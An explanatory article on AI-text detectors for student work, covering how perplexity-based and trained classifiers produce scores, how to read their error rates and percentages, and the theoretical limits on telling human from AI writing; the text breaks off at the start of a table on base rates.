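# Detecting AI-written student work: what detectors can and cannot show about short answers, code, paraphrase and mixed authorship

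## Deciding from a finished text whether a student wrote it

An AI-text detector is software that estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a finished text. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another, according to how probable each is given the text so far. Detectors reached thousands of schools and universities in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most return a percentage or a label. A flag is a detector's report that a text is AI-written, whether or not the report is correct.

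A teacher who sets an essay as homework gets back only the finished text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes detection as an inverse problem, in which the process has to be inferred from its outcome. It compares the task with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator questions unseen respondents to tell the machine from the human. The interrogator can follow up an odd answer, but a detector has only a fixed text to analyse, and quite different histories can produce the same text. A student may write a plain paragraph that a model could as easily have produced, or rework a model's paragraph until nothing of its style remains. Watermarks, which a developer builds into a model's wording, and records of the writing process, such as drafts and version histories, supply information that ordinary finished prose lacks.

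### One score, three questions

A detector measures how closely a text resembles AI output. A high score doesn't by itself show that a model produced the text or that the student broke a rule. Getting from resemblance to a broken rule takes several inferences, and Schnell argues that each needs its own evidence. Even if a model produced the text, he adds, an assessor must establish what this particular student did before deciding whether they broke a rule. In a group project, for instance, a model may have written a paragraph that only one of four students pasted in.

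Text written without AI can still resemble AI output closely enough for a detector to flag it. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane ran excerpts from her own 2019 book through a detector, which reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one passage. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) gives a likely reason from the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch: many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a passage is, and text from a model's own training data tends to score as unusually predictable. An unpublished student essay would not have that problem, but people write predictable prose for other reasons.

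Knowing that AI produced some of a text does not establish that the student broke a rule. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) point out in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* that authorised and acknowledged use of AI is not misconduct in itself. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that commercial detectors, run on published abstracts, penalised acceptable AI-assisted editing. The same problem affects statistics about whole student populations. Turnitin (2023), the company behind the most widely known detector, reported that 9.6% of the 38.5 million submissions it had processed by 14 May 2023 contained more than 20% AI writing. It added that the count included assignments where teachers had allowed or even required AI. The 9.6% would therefore not be a rate of cheating even if every flag were right.

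Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, note that many university policies forbid AI "in assessment" without saying when assessment begins. If a student asks a chatbot for ideas after receiving the task, that is an offence if assessment begins when the task is received, but it may be fine if assessment covers only the production of the final submission. Analysing the finished text cannot settle which reading of the policy is correct.

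The label "AI-written" raises a further difficulty, because people can define it differently. Schnell describes one writer who asks a model only to correct grammar, another who accepts a model's outline but writes every sentence, and a third who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and rebuilds each paragraph. Whoever assembles the test data for a detector applies some rule g that turns each document's full history, Z, into a label, Y = g(Z). The detector then tries to guess Y from the finished text, X. Even if it guesses Y very well, that is of little use to a teacher who draws the line somewhere else.

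A result such as "98% AI" is also ambiguous. It might be a probability, a share of sentences, or a raw score on a scale that ends at 100. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* defines the tool's percentage as the share of qualifying text, meaning prose sentences in a longer piece of writing, that its model identifies as likely AI-generated. A score of 40% therefore means that the detector identified about two fifths of the qualifying text as likely AI-generated, not that there is a 40% chance the student used AI.

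### Plagiarism checking has a source to show

A teacher can check a text-matching result against its source, but an AI detector's score comes with no source to check. Teachers had used text-matching software for some two decades before detectors arrived, and they may be tempted to read the new score in the same way. Text-matching software compares a submission with stored documents and web pages and returns the passages that coincide, so the teacher can open the source and compare the two. Weber-Wulff and colleagues cite a 2020 test in which these programs marked innocent passages as plagiarism, but a teacher can usually see such a mistake by looking at the match. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *The question of AI detection* calls an AI detector's result a statistical guess based on patterns, with no comparison against something that exists.

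Text-matching software is not enough to detect AI writing, because a model chooses its words partly at random and so rarely reproduces a findable source. In one experiment that Weber-Wulff and colleagues review, researchers ran 50 ChatGPT essays through two text-matching systems, and 40 of them scored 20% or less for similarity. Turnitin now reports both a similarity score and an AI-writing score, which it says are independent of each other. Neither score establishes misconduct. In *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, Chechitelli, writing as Turnitin's chief product officer, says that the company does not determine misconduct even when text matches a source.

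Bassett and colleagues argue that detectors should have no place in education because nobody can independently confirm a flag on real student work. The premise is largely right for a flag taken alone, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion, since evidence can be strong without being conclusive. Schnell allows that a text far more probable as model output than as human writing can justify a large change in a reader's belief about who wrote it. Because flags on student work are hard to confirm, even someone who has used a detector for three years will rarely have learned which flags were correct, and so can't say from experience how often it errs. Error rates have to come from tests on texts of known origin.

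### GLTR, OpenAI's classifier and Turnitin

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), an early tool, helps a human reader judge a text by colouring each word according to its rank among a language model's predictions at that point: green for the top ten, yellow for the top hundred, red for the top thousand and purple for anything lower. Human texts had more red and purple words. The researchers asked 35 students on a language-processing course to judge five texts without the colours and then, after a short tutorial, five with them. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. The coloured round always came second, so practice and the tutorial may explain part of the gain. The machine texts came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and from a Washington Post system that wrote up local sports results and elections, both very different from current models.

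OpenAI's detector, released on 31 January 2023, gave a label instead of a coloured page. OpenAI built this classifier by further training a language model on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic. OpenAI's announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), reports that on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts as likely AI-written and wrongly gave the same label to 9% of the human-written texts.

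These two figures have different denominators: the 26% is a share of the AI-written texts, and the 9% is a share of the human-written ones. TechSpot's *OpenAI says "AI classifier" tool can detect AI-written text* instead gives the false positives as 9% of the whole challenge set. If half the set had been human-written, they would have made up 4.5% of it. The 26% is not the classifier's overall accuracy either, because it leaves out the human-written texts. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters and unreliable on code, and that nobody should use it as a primary means of decision. The company withdrew it on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

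By then Turnitin had given far more teachers access to a detector. According to its launch announcement of 4 April (Turnitin, 2023), over 10,700 institutions and 2.1 million educators would find the new score in the system they already used to check for plagiarism. An early version of the announcement, eSchool News' *Turnitin Turns On AI Writing Detection Capabilities for Educators and Institutions* (2023), says that the company flagged text only when "98 percent sure", to keep the share of human writing wrongly flagged under 1%. The 98 percent is the confidence threshold Turnitin set for flagging text, not a measured success rate.

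Seven weeks later Turnitin reported that results in real-world use differed from those in its laboratory. It raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and put an asterisk beside scores under 20%, where it had found more false positives. Since July 2024 it has shown no number for scores from 1% to 19%.

In an independent test of 14 first-generation detectors in 2023, including Turnitin's, Weber-Wulff and colleagues found the tools neither accurate nor reliable, and biased towards classifying text as human-written. Those results are more than three years old and may not apply to every current product. NPR describes a test published in June 2026 that ran four detectors on 160 academic papers. Pangram, the most consistently accurate, correctly identified AI use in 37 of the 40 papers that combined human and AI text. Different tools can still reach very different conclusions about the same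 text, so an error rate means little without the name of the tool, its version and the kind of text tested.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector gives each of 200 essays a score from 0 to 100. Students wrote 100 of the essays and a model wrote the other 100. The detector flags every essay that scores above a chosen threshold. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens at three thresholds.

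| Threshold | AI essays flagged | AI essays missed | Human essays flagged | Human essays cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 87.5% |
| 50 | 85 | 15 | 8 | 92 | 88.5% |
| 80 | 60 | 40 | 1 | 99 | 79.5% |

A false positive is a human essay that the detector flags, and a false negative is an AI essay that it misses. At a threshold of 50, the detector flags 8 of the 100 human essays, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 8%. It catches 85 of the 100 AI essays, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 85%, and misses the other 15, a false-negative rate of 15%. Accuracy is the share of all 200 essays that the detector gets right. On the same 200 essays, a detector with OpenAI's published rates would catch 26 AI essays, miss 74 and wrongly flag 9 students, for an accuracy of 58.5%.

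In 2023, Turnitin gave a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, which it explained as four human-written sentences in every 100 highlighted ones. That is the share of flags that are wrong, whereas the FPR is the share of human writing that gets flagged. Because the two rates have different denominators, they can differ widely, depending on how much of the writing is AI-written.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Going from 50 to 80 spares seven students a false flag and lets another 25 AI essays through. No setting in the table gets rid of both errors, because some human essays score higher than some AI essays. Schnell states the general limit. If human and AI texts are equally common, the smallest average error that any detector can reach is

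½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of texts lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if no text could come from both. For the scores in the table, grouped into the four bands that the thresholds mark off, TV is 0.85 − 0.08 = 0.77. The formula then gives 11.5%, which is exactly the error at the middle threshold (23 wrong out of 200). A better detector can draw more information out of the words, but it cannot find what the words do not contain. OpenAI's example of the extreme case was a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

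AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI essay scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented detector has an AUROC of about 0.94, with pairs in the same band counted as half. AUROC can change sharply with the test material. The technology site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 on its validation set and 0.66 on the challenge set.

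For a teacher, though, 0.94 makes a detector look more useful than it is. More than four fifths of that area comes from thresholds that would flag over 20 human essays in every 100, which no school could defend. Accuracy counts a missed AI essay and a wrongly flagged student as equally bad. In the table, accuracy is higher at the threshold of 50, which wrongly flags eight students, than at the threshold of 80, which wrongly flags one. Accuracy also depends on the mix of human and machine texts. In the GLTR experiment, three of every five texts were machine-made, so a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%, better than the class did without the colours.

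A test is more informative if it first limits how many honest students the detector wrongly flags. The tester calibrates the detector by running it on texts that people are known to have written and setting the threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of them, then measures how many AI essays it still catches. The invented detector has a TPR of 60% at an FPR of 1%, which a teacher can compare directly with another tool's TPR at the same FPR. Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, says in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that the company likewise accepts missing some AI-written text and tests to keep false positives under 1%.

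How far a low FPR can be trusted depends on the human texts used to measure it. In the table, 1% is a single essay, and another hundred students might easily have produced three false flags or none. Turnitin's 2023 check used 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT. That sample is large enough that chance matters little, but its writers may differ from the students in a particular class. OpenAI also set its classifier's threshold to keep false positives low, but the classifier still flagged 9% of the human texts in the challenge set.

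## How a detector turns a text into a score

Some detectors run a text through an existing language model and compute a statistic from the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens. Researchers call these detectors zero-shot because they need no labelled examples of human and AI writing. Other detectors, including GPTZero and Pangram, two of the main commercial products, are classifiers trained on such examples, sometimes millions of them. Zero-shot detectors measure how predictable a text is, though popular explanations often describe all detectors this way.

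### Perplexity and rank

For each token in a text, a detector can look up the probability that a language model gave it. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number that measures how surprising the text is to that model. For a text of L tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given everything before it. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among three equally likely tokens.

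A four-token answer might have token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, with a mean of −1.040, so the perplexity is exp(1.040) = 2.83. If the last token is instead a rarer word with a probability of 0.01, the mean falls to −1.844 and the perplexity more than doubles, to 6.32. In a 400-token text with the same pattern, the same change to one word raises the perplexity only from 2.83 to 2.85.

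Scores for real texts also vary less when the passages are longer. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, used GPT-2 to score passages from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews. The average log probability per token had a standard deviation of 1.37 among human passages of 10 tokens and 0.42 among human passages of 200 tokens.

Perplexity detectors rely on the assumption that a language model can predict another model's output more easily than a person's writing. This is true on average. In Janga and Zhan's 200-token passages, the averages correspond to a perplexity of about 32 for the human texts and 20 for texts from two open models. But the two groups overlap heavily. The gap between the averages was 0.46 on the logarithmic scale, and the standard deviation within each group was about as large. Plain writing can also lower a text's perplexity, which is one reason some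 early detectors wrongly flagged second-language writers. Likelihood scores can fail altogether on program code.

Log-rank uses each token's position in the model's list of predictions instead of its probability:

log-rank = (1/L) × Σ log rᵢ,

where rᵢ is 1 for the model's top prediction, 2 for the next, and so on. A top prediction adds 0 to the sum and a token ranked 1,000th adds 6.9. The assumption is that generators mostly pick from the top of the list, the same pattern that GLTR's colours make visible. The logarithm stops one very odd word from swamping the average. In tests on news articles by Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, raw rank had a mean AUROC of 0.76 across five open models, average log probability 0.83 and log-rank 0.87. Log-rank ignores how sure the model was, though. A top prediction counts as 0 whether its probability was 0.9 or 0.1.

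### Comparing a text with its alternatives

The request behind a text can make it surprising or predictable, whoever wrote it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the "capybara problem" in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given that request, but a detector has only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysics" are an improbable pair. The resulting high perplexity makes the text look human-written. Several later methods therefore compare the text's probability with that of plausible alternatives.

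DetectGPT compares a passage with light rewrites of itself. A separate model, T5, fills in blanks at random places covering about 15% of the words, and it does this about 100 times. A scoring model then computes the log probability of the original, x, and of each rewrite, x̃. The detector calculates

d(x) = log p(x) − mean of log p(x̃),

divides the result by the standard deviation across the rewrites, and flags the passage if the answer exceeds a threshold. Suppose the original has a log probability of −200 and the rewrites average −218, with a standard deviation of 6. Then d is 18 and the final score is 3.

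The method assumes that a model's output lies near a local peak of that model's own probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely. A small change to human writing may make it more or less likely. Mitchell and colleagues therefore call the method a test of curvature. They show that d is approximately −½ tr(H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log probability and tr(H), the sum of its diagonal, measures how log probability curves around the passage. At a peak, it curves down in every direction, so d is positive. On fake news articles generated by the open model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT achieved an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method.

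A hundred rewrites take a long time to score. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, kept the original text in place and looked at the alternatives for each token separately. Their score is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ is the log probability to expect if a model had drawn each token at random from its own predictions, and σ is the standard deviation of such draws. Suppose that at some point the model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each. The expected log probability there is −1.04. A writer who uses the likeliest word scores −0.69, which is 0.35 above expectation, and a writer who uses either of the others falls 0.35 below it. Because the comparison allows for how uncertain the model was, an unusual word costs less where many words would have fitted.

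Bao and colleagues assume that models tend to choose statistically likely words, while people choose words for their meaning. In their tests on news text, machine passages scored around 3 and human ones around 0. However, if a generator drew every token exactly in proportion to the scoring model's probabilities, the differences above and below expectation would cancel and its text would also average 0. To average higher, it has to favour likely words more strongly than that. Gehrmann and colleagues named such "biased sampling" as a core assumption of GLTR. They also noted that a generator forced to use unlikely words might evade the tool, though its text would be less coherent.

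The change made detection about 340 times faster, cutting a job from roughly 22 hours with DetectGPT to about four minutes with Fast-DetectGPT. It also improved detection of text from closed models. Both methods work best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text, but ChatGPT's token probabilities were not available, so a detector had to score its text with a different model. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.72 for DetectGPT.

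Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models:

B = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity.

The numerator is the logarithm of the ordinary perplexity, so it measures how surprising the actual tokens are to one model. The denominator measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) log p₂(v).

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give it at position i. An unusual topic tends to raise both parts of the ratio. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text, assuming the two models resemble each other more than a human writer resembles either. The capybara passage had a perplexity score of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, but its ratio was 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged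 it. DetectGPT classified the same passage as human-written.

In 2024 Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts on several datasets at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Such a result may not last, because the scoring models stay the same while the generators change. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company of that name, reports that open-source detectors did very poorly on scientific abstracts and on reviews written by late-2025 models, and attributes this to the older language models that the detectors use for scoring. The company sells a competing product, but Bao and colleagues' results also show that a mismatch between the generator and the scoring model affects detection.

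### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A developer can also let training determine which signals matter. *Ghostbuster* (Verma, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) still starts with token probabilities, which it gets by passing each document through four weak language models, from a simple count of word frequencies to an early version of GPT-3. A search program combines the lists of probabilities, for instance by subtracting one model's from another's, and reduces each combination to a single number such as its maximum or variance. It keeps the combinations that best separate human from AI documents. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, then produces the score.

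Other classifiers use hand-made features of style, such as the number of words in each sentence, how much sentence length varies, and the number of distinct words divided by the total. Anyone can inspect these measurements, but they miss whatever their designer did not think to count. For example, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" about 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. None of the study's 14 style features captured this, but a classifier that reads the raw text can use it.

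RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often adapt for detection, converts the tokens of the raw text into a long list of numbers, and an added final layer turns that list into one score. During training, called fine-tuning, a program repeatedly goes through the whole training collection, compares each score with the correct label and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error. For their RoBERTa detector in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) labelled essays that students wrote before ChatGPT as human and essays that a model wrote from the task description alone as AI. The training data contained no student essays that a model had edited, so the classifier learned only the difference between the two extremes.

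A fine-tuned detector can do very well on the kinds of text it was trained on and poorly on others. Verma and colleagues measured this with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of AI texts that the detector catches. Their RoBERTa classifier reached an F1 of 97.4 out of 100 on student essays when its training data included other student essays, but 71.4 when they trained it only on news and creative writing. The same change lowered Ghostbuster's F1 only from 99.5 to 97.7. A detector that used perplexity alone scored 93.4 on student essays in the same test, but 49.0 on creative writing. All the AI texts in these comparisons came from the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

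### What style-based classifiers rely on

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, March 2026) investigates the cause of such failures. The researchers started with 38 features covering length, vocabulary, grammar, readability and style, then dropped the least useful until 30 remained. They trained four standard kinds of classifier on each of two public collections. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction. COLING is far larger and more varied, including student essays, scientific papers and peer reviews. The best classifier trained on PAN CLEF had an F1 of 97.3 on that collection but only 76.6 on COLING. Another classifier's F1 fell from 96.9 to 67.2.

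The researchers used SHAP to measure how much each feature influenced the classifiers' scores. SHAP gives each feature a share of a prediction by averaging how much the score changes when that feature is added to different combinations of the others. In the PAN CLEF collection, the most influential feature was the variety of parts of speech. In COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how far a standard compression program could shrink the text. This difference suggests that the classifiers had not found a general mark of machine writing.

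The study found that human sentences vary more in length than AI ones in both PAN CLEF and COLING, but a cut-off that suits one collection can fail on the other. In PAN CLEF, the standard deviation of sentence length averaged 14.7 words for human texts and 8.6 for AI texts, so a cut-off of 11 or 12 would separate the averages well. In COLING, the human average was 8.9, so the same cut-off would classify the typical human text as AI-written.

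Paragraph count is a worse cue because it depends on formatting. Among the COLING texts, the AI texts that the classifier flagged had a median of one paragraph, and so did the human texts that it wrongly flagged. The human texts that it cleared had a median of 17. A student could change this feature without changing any words, by pasting an essay into a form that strips out line breaks. The compression measure depends partly on length and subject. Short texts also caused errors, because there is little in them for such features to measure.

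The COLING result also shows that a classifier can have a high F1 score despite many false flags. The best classifier there had a published F1 of 80.3. In an analysis of 10,000 test texts, it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human-written ones, an FPR of 74%. Its F1 on those texts works out to about 81, but flagging every text would have scored 77 because most of them were AI-written.

The study's test on newer models contained no human texts, so it could not measure false positives. The COLING classifier missed only 3% of GPT-5.2 texts, but a low miss rate is expected from a tool that flags three quarters of human writing. It still missed 18% of Gemini 3 Pro texts. The PAN CLEF classifier, which had a false positive rate of 6% on its own collection, missed 23% of the GPT-5.2 texts and under 1% of the Gemini texts. A teacher could not predict from these results how well either classifier would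 detect text from the next model.

Combining the four kinds of classifier raised the average F1 on the Ghostbuster texts, which none of them had trained on, from 64.0 for the best single PAN CLEF classifier to 94.6. The findings show that a high score on one collection is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another. Pudasaini and colleagues built these classifiers themselves, so their results don't establish that any commercial detector counts paragraphs.

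### How Pangram and GPTZero are built

Commercial developers try to avoid such shortcuts through the choice of training data. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe a neural network trained on human documents and AI "mirrors", texts that closely match the human ones in content. If the two classes cover the same subjects, the network can't separate them by subject. The training then concentrates on mistakes:

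1. An initial classifier learns from a sample of human texts and their mirrors.
2. It scores a large pool of human documents, all from 2021 or earlier, drawn from about 28 million.
3. The developers add the documents that it wrongly flagged to the training data, with new mirrors, and train it again.

Emi and Spero, who founded Pangram Labs, say they adopted this procedure because most examples were so easy that the network soon classified nearly all of them correctly and stopped improving. They decided against using perplexity because it fails on human texts that language models have seen in training, such as the Declaration of Independence, and because nobody can compute it exactly for a closed model.

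That report describes an early version. *Pangram 3.1*, the January 2026 model card by Emi, Thai and colleagues, describes a detector that is still a trained neural network but can also classify text that blends human and AI wording throughout. It does this with EditLens, a method the company published separately. The next major version came out on 29 July 2026, according to eesel's *Pangram 4*.

GPTZero is the usual example of a tool that measures perplexity. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes it as feeding a small classifier both perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. That description was partly right in 2023, when Verma and colleagues described GPTZero as a mixture of supervised training, perplexity, variation in perplexity and internet search. By February 2026, Adam and colleagues were describing a deep-learning classifier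 trained on labelled texts. They chose this approach because such classifiers do better than zero-shot methods on the kinds of text they were trained on. The company keeps the exact architecture secret.

GPTZero's training reduces the sum of two errors, one for the label of the whole document and one for the labels of its sentences. The developers look for accidental cues in the data, including formatting, and remove them before training. The company also collects texts whose results users have disputed, to find the kinds of writing on which the detector does badly.

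A student can't refute a GPTZero or Pangram flag just by showing that the essay has high perplexity. But predictable prose may still affect these tools' scores. A network can learn to use predictable wording if it helps separate human from AI writing in the training data, even if nobody programs in a perplexity formula.

### What the displayed percentage means

The main products' scores measure different things. In the table, Turnitin's definition comes from the company's guide to its report, GPTZero's from Adam and colleagues, and Pangram's from the description of version 3.3's output in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026).

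| Product | What the detector returns | What "60%" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | One percentage for the document | The detector identified about 60% of the qualifying prose as likely AI-generated |
| GPTZero | Probabilities for three classes: Human, AI and Mixed | For the AI class, a probability of 0.6, with the other 0.4 divided between Human and Mixed |
| Pangram 3.3 | A label, an AI-assistance score and a confidence value for each stretch of text | It depends which of these the figure comes from, and how someone combined the stretches |

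GPTZero added the Mixed class to stop using one number for both its confidence and the amount of AI text. Its AI class includes a subclass called Polished, for text that a person wrote and a model then improved in grammar, spelling or clarity. A student who wrote every sentence and then had a chatbot tidy the essay could therefore receive an AI label that is correct by GPTZero's definition.

GPTZero also scores individual sentences in two ways. One score gives the probability that AI wrote the sentence. The other, from a feature called Deep Scan, estimates how much the sentence affects the result for the whole document. A sentence that stands out in Deep Scan is therefore not necessarily the one most likely to be AI-written.

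The meaning of Pangram's scores has changed between versions. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used version 2, which gave each segment a probability of being AI-written and then produced an overall confidence score and label. Version 3 uses EditLens scores, which reflect the extent of AI involvement. In the research version that *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* tested, a score below 0.16 meant human, 0.16 to 0.63 meant AI-edited, and anything higher meant AI-generated. A score of 0.5 on that scale therefore classifies the text as AI-edited and does not mean there is a 50% chance that AI wrote it.

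A long document's result also depends on how the scores for its parts are combined. For example, four stretches of equal length might score 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 on the EditLens scale. One of the four counts as AI-generated, which gives 25%. Two have a label other than human, which gives 50%. The average score is 0.325, or about 33%. The study of the book market used the second method, so its percentage for each book was the share of stretches that Pangram labelled as anything other than human-written.

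*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) discusses reports from Pangram 4.1 and treats their percentages as the detector's outputs, not as established proportions of AI-written text. It adds that the model card for 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference sections from the tool's intended use, and that extracting text from a PDF can introduce errors. A teacher who uploads a whole PDF, including the bibliography, may therefore get a figure based partly on text the tool was not designed to assess.

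Even simple labels from two products may not match. The newspaper study ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram 2 had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human, counting GPTZero's Mixed label as AI. The tools agreed on 88.2% of the articles. Of the 500 articles Pangram had labelled AI, GPTZero classified 108 as human, but it classified only 10 of the other 500 as AI.

When a chatbot is asked "How much of this is AI-written?", it generates a number as part of its reply, so the number need not come from any measurement of token probabilities. It can still be useful. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) prompted leading models to report the AI share of a document and counted a share of at least 0.5 as a flag. The models wrongly flagged few fully human documents. That result applies to the study's prompts and documents, and a teacher who words the question differently may get different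 answers.

When a percentage does express confidence, it also depends on the texts the maker used to calibrate the detector. Schnell points out that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may not give correct probabilities in a class where AI-written submissions are much rarer or much more common.

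## Working out what a flag is worth

How much a flag should change a teacher's mind depends on how often the detector flags AI writing, how often it flags human writing, and how common AI writing was among the submissions. Overlap between human and AI writing limits how far a detector can reduce both missed AI writing and false flags on human writing.

### The smallest possible error

Schnell derives the limit, ½ × (1 − TV), by giving the detector every advantage. Imagine two lotteries over all possible essays. The human lottery produces essay x with probability P_H(x), and the AI lottery produces it with probability P_A(x). Half of the essays come from each lottery, and the detector knows both sets of probabilities exactly. Its best rule is to name whichever lottery is likelier to produce x. It is wrong when the essay came from the less likely one, so x adds half of the smaller probability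 to the average error. Over all essays,

smallest average error = ½ × Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x)).

The smaller of two numbers a and b equals ½(a + b − |a − b|), and each lottery's probabilities add up to 1. The sum of the minimums is therefore 1 − ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|. The term ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)| is the total variation distance, TV, so half the sum of the minimums is ½ × (1 − TV).

Suppose a question has only four possible answers. Students give A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and a model gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The best detector clears A and B and flags C and D. It wrongly flags 20% of the students and misses 30% of the AI answers, for an average error of 25%. The smaller probabilities for each answer add up to 0.5, so the formula also gives 25%. Only answer D is proof of AI use, because students never give it. Being certain that AI wrote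 an ordinary essay would likewise mean claiming that no person could have written it, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim".

The size of the overlap has to be measured, because the formula doesn't give it, and it may be very small for long texts. Test results set an upper limit on the overlap, because a detector's TPR minus its FPR can't exceed TV. TV is the largest gap between the two sources' probabilities for any set of texts, and the texts a detector flags are one such set. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports a TPR of 98.7% for Pangram on texts from GPT-4.1, with no false flags on 1,992 human passages. Sampling error aside, TV for those texts is at least 0.987, so the smallest possible average error is at most 0.65%.

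That figure applies to those texts, which were mostly novels, news and reviews. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild in an exam write very differently. AI writing doesn't have one either, because the output changes with the model and the prompt. Human and AI writing may therefore be easy to separate in one test but overlap much more in a set of lab reports.

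### Garland's argument from student diversity

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that because students write differently, any useful detector must falsely accuse some of them. An assessor usually doesn't know how a particular student writes, so "this student wrote it" covers many possible styles, which makes it what statisticians call a composite hypothesis. Each student also has their own false positive rate.

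Take a student whose writing lies within a TV distance δ of AI output. The detector's flag rates for that student and for the AI can differ by at most δ, so a detector that flags most AI essays must also flag most of that student's. If a share π of the students write this close to AI output, then

average FPR ≥ π × (TPR − δ).

In Garland's example, a detector catches 80% of AI essays, and 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI output. The detector must then flag at least 75% of the essays those students write themselves, so its average false positive rate is at least 7.5%. If 10,000 students each submit an assignment, that means at least 750 false flags.

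The algebra is correct, but nobody has measured the 10% or the 0.05. Garland calls them illustrative and says they were chosen to reproduce false-positive rates reported in other studies, so they can't also explain why those rates were high. Garland argues that the values are plausible because early detectors often falsely flagged second-language essays. But a weak detector may flag an essay that a better one could tell apart from AI writing. Garland concedes much the same elsewhere in the paper, noting that a classifier's failure to separate two groups doesn't prove they are close.

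The inequality also works in reverse, so a high TPR and a low measured FPR imply that few people in the test write very close to AI output. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays that applicants to an American master's programme had submitted before ChatGPT was available. The group was diverse, with about half of the programme's applicants coming from institutions abroad. In the worst of three years, GPTZero labelled 0.3% of the essays as AI with high confidence. If it catches 80% of AI essays at that setting, which the study could not check, at most 0.4% of the applicants wrote within 0.05 of AI output (0.3% divided by 0.75), whereas Garland's example assumes 25 times as many.

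Garland's second result is harder to answer. If a university requires that no individual student face an FPR above some limit, the detector's TPR cannot exceed that limit plus δ*, the distance between AI output and the closest student. With a limit of 1% and a closest student at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. One such student is enough to impose this cap but would barely change the average FPR over thousands of essays, so a low average does not guarantee every student a low risk.

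Any overlap therefore makes some false flags unavoidable, but Garland's argument doesn't show that there must be many. Garland also says that the argument applies only to judgements made from a single finished text. A school can look at other evidence before acting on a flag, so a false flag need not become a false accusation.

### From error rates to the worth of a flag

A tester knows who wrote each text and asks how often the detector flags it. A teacher knows that the detector has flagged a text and asks who wrote it. Bayes' theorem connects the two questions through the base rate b, the share of submissions that really are AI-written before anyone runs a detector:

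share of flags that are right = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

Take 1,000 submissions, each written entirely by a student or entirely by a model, and a detector with a TPR of 90%.

| AI-written submissions | FPR | AI submissions flagged | Human submissions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
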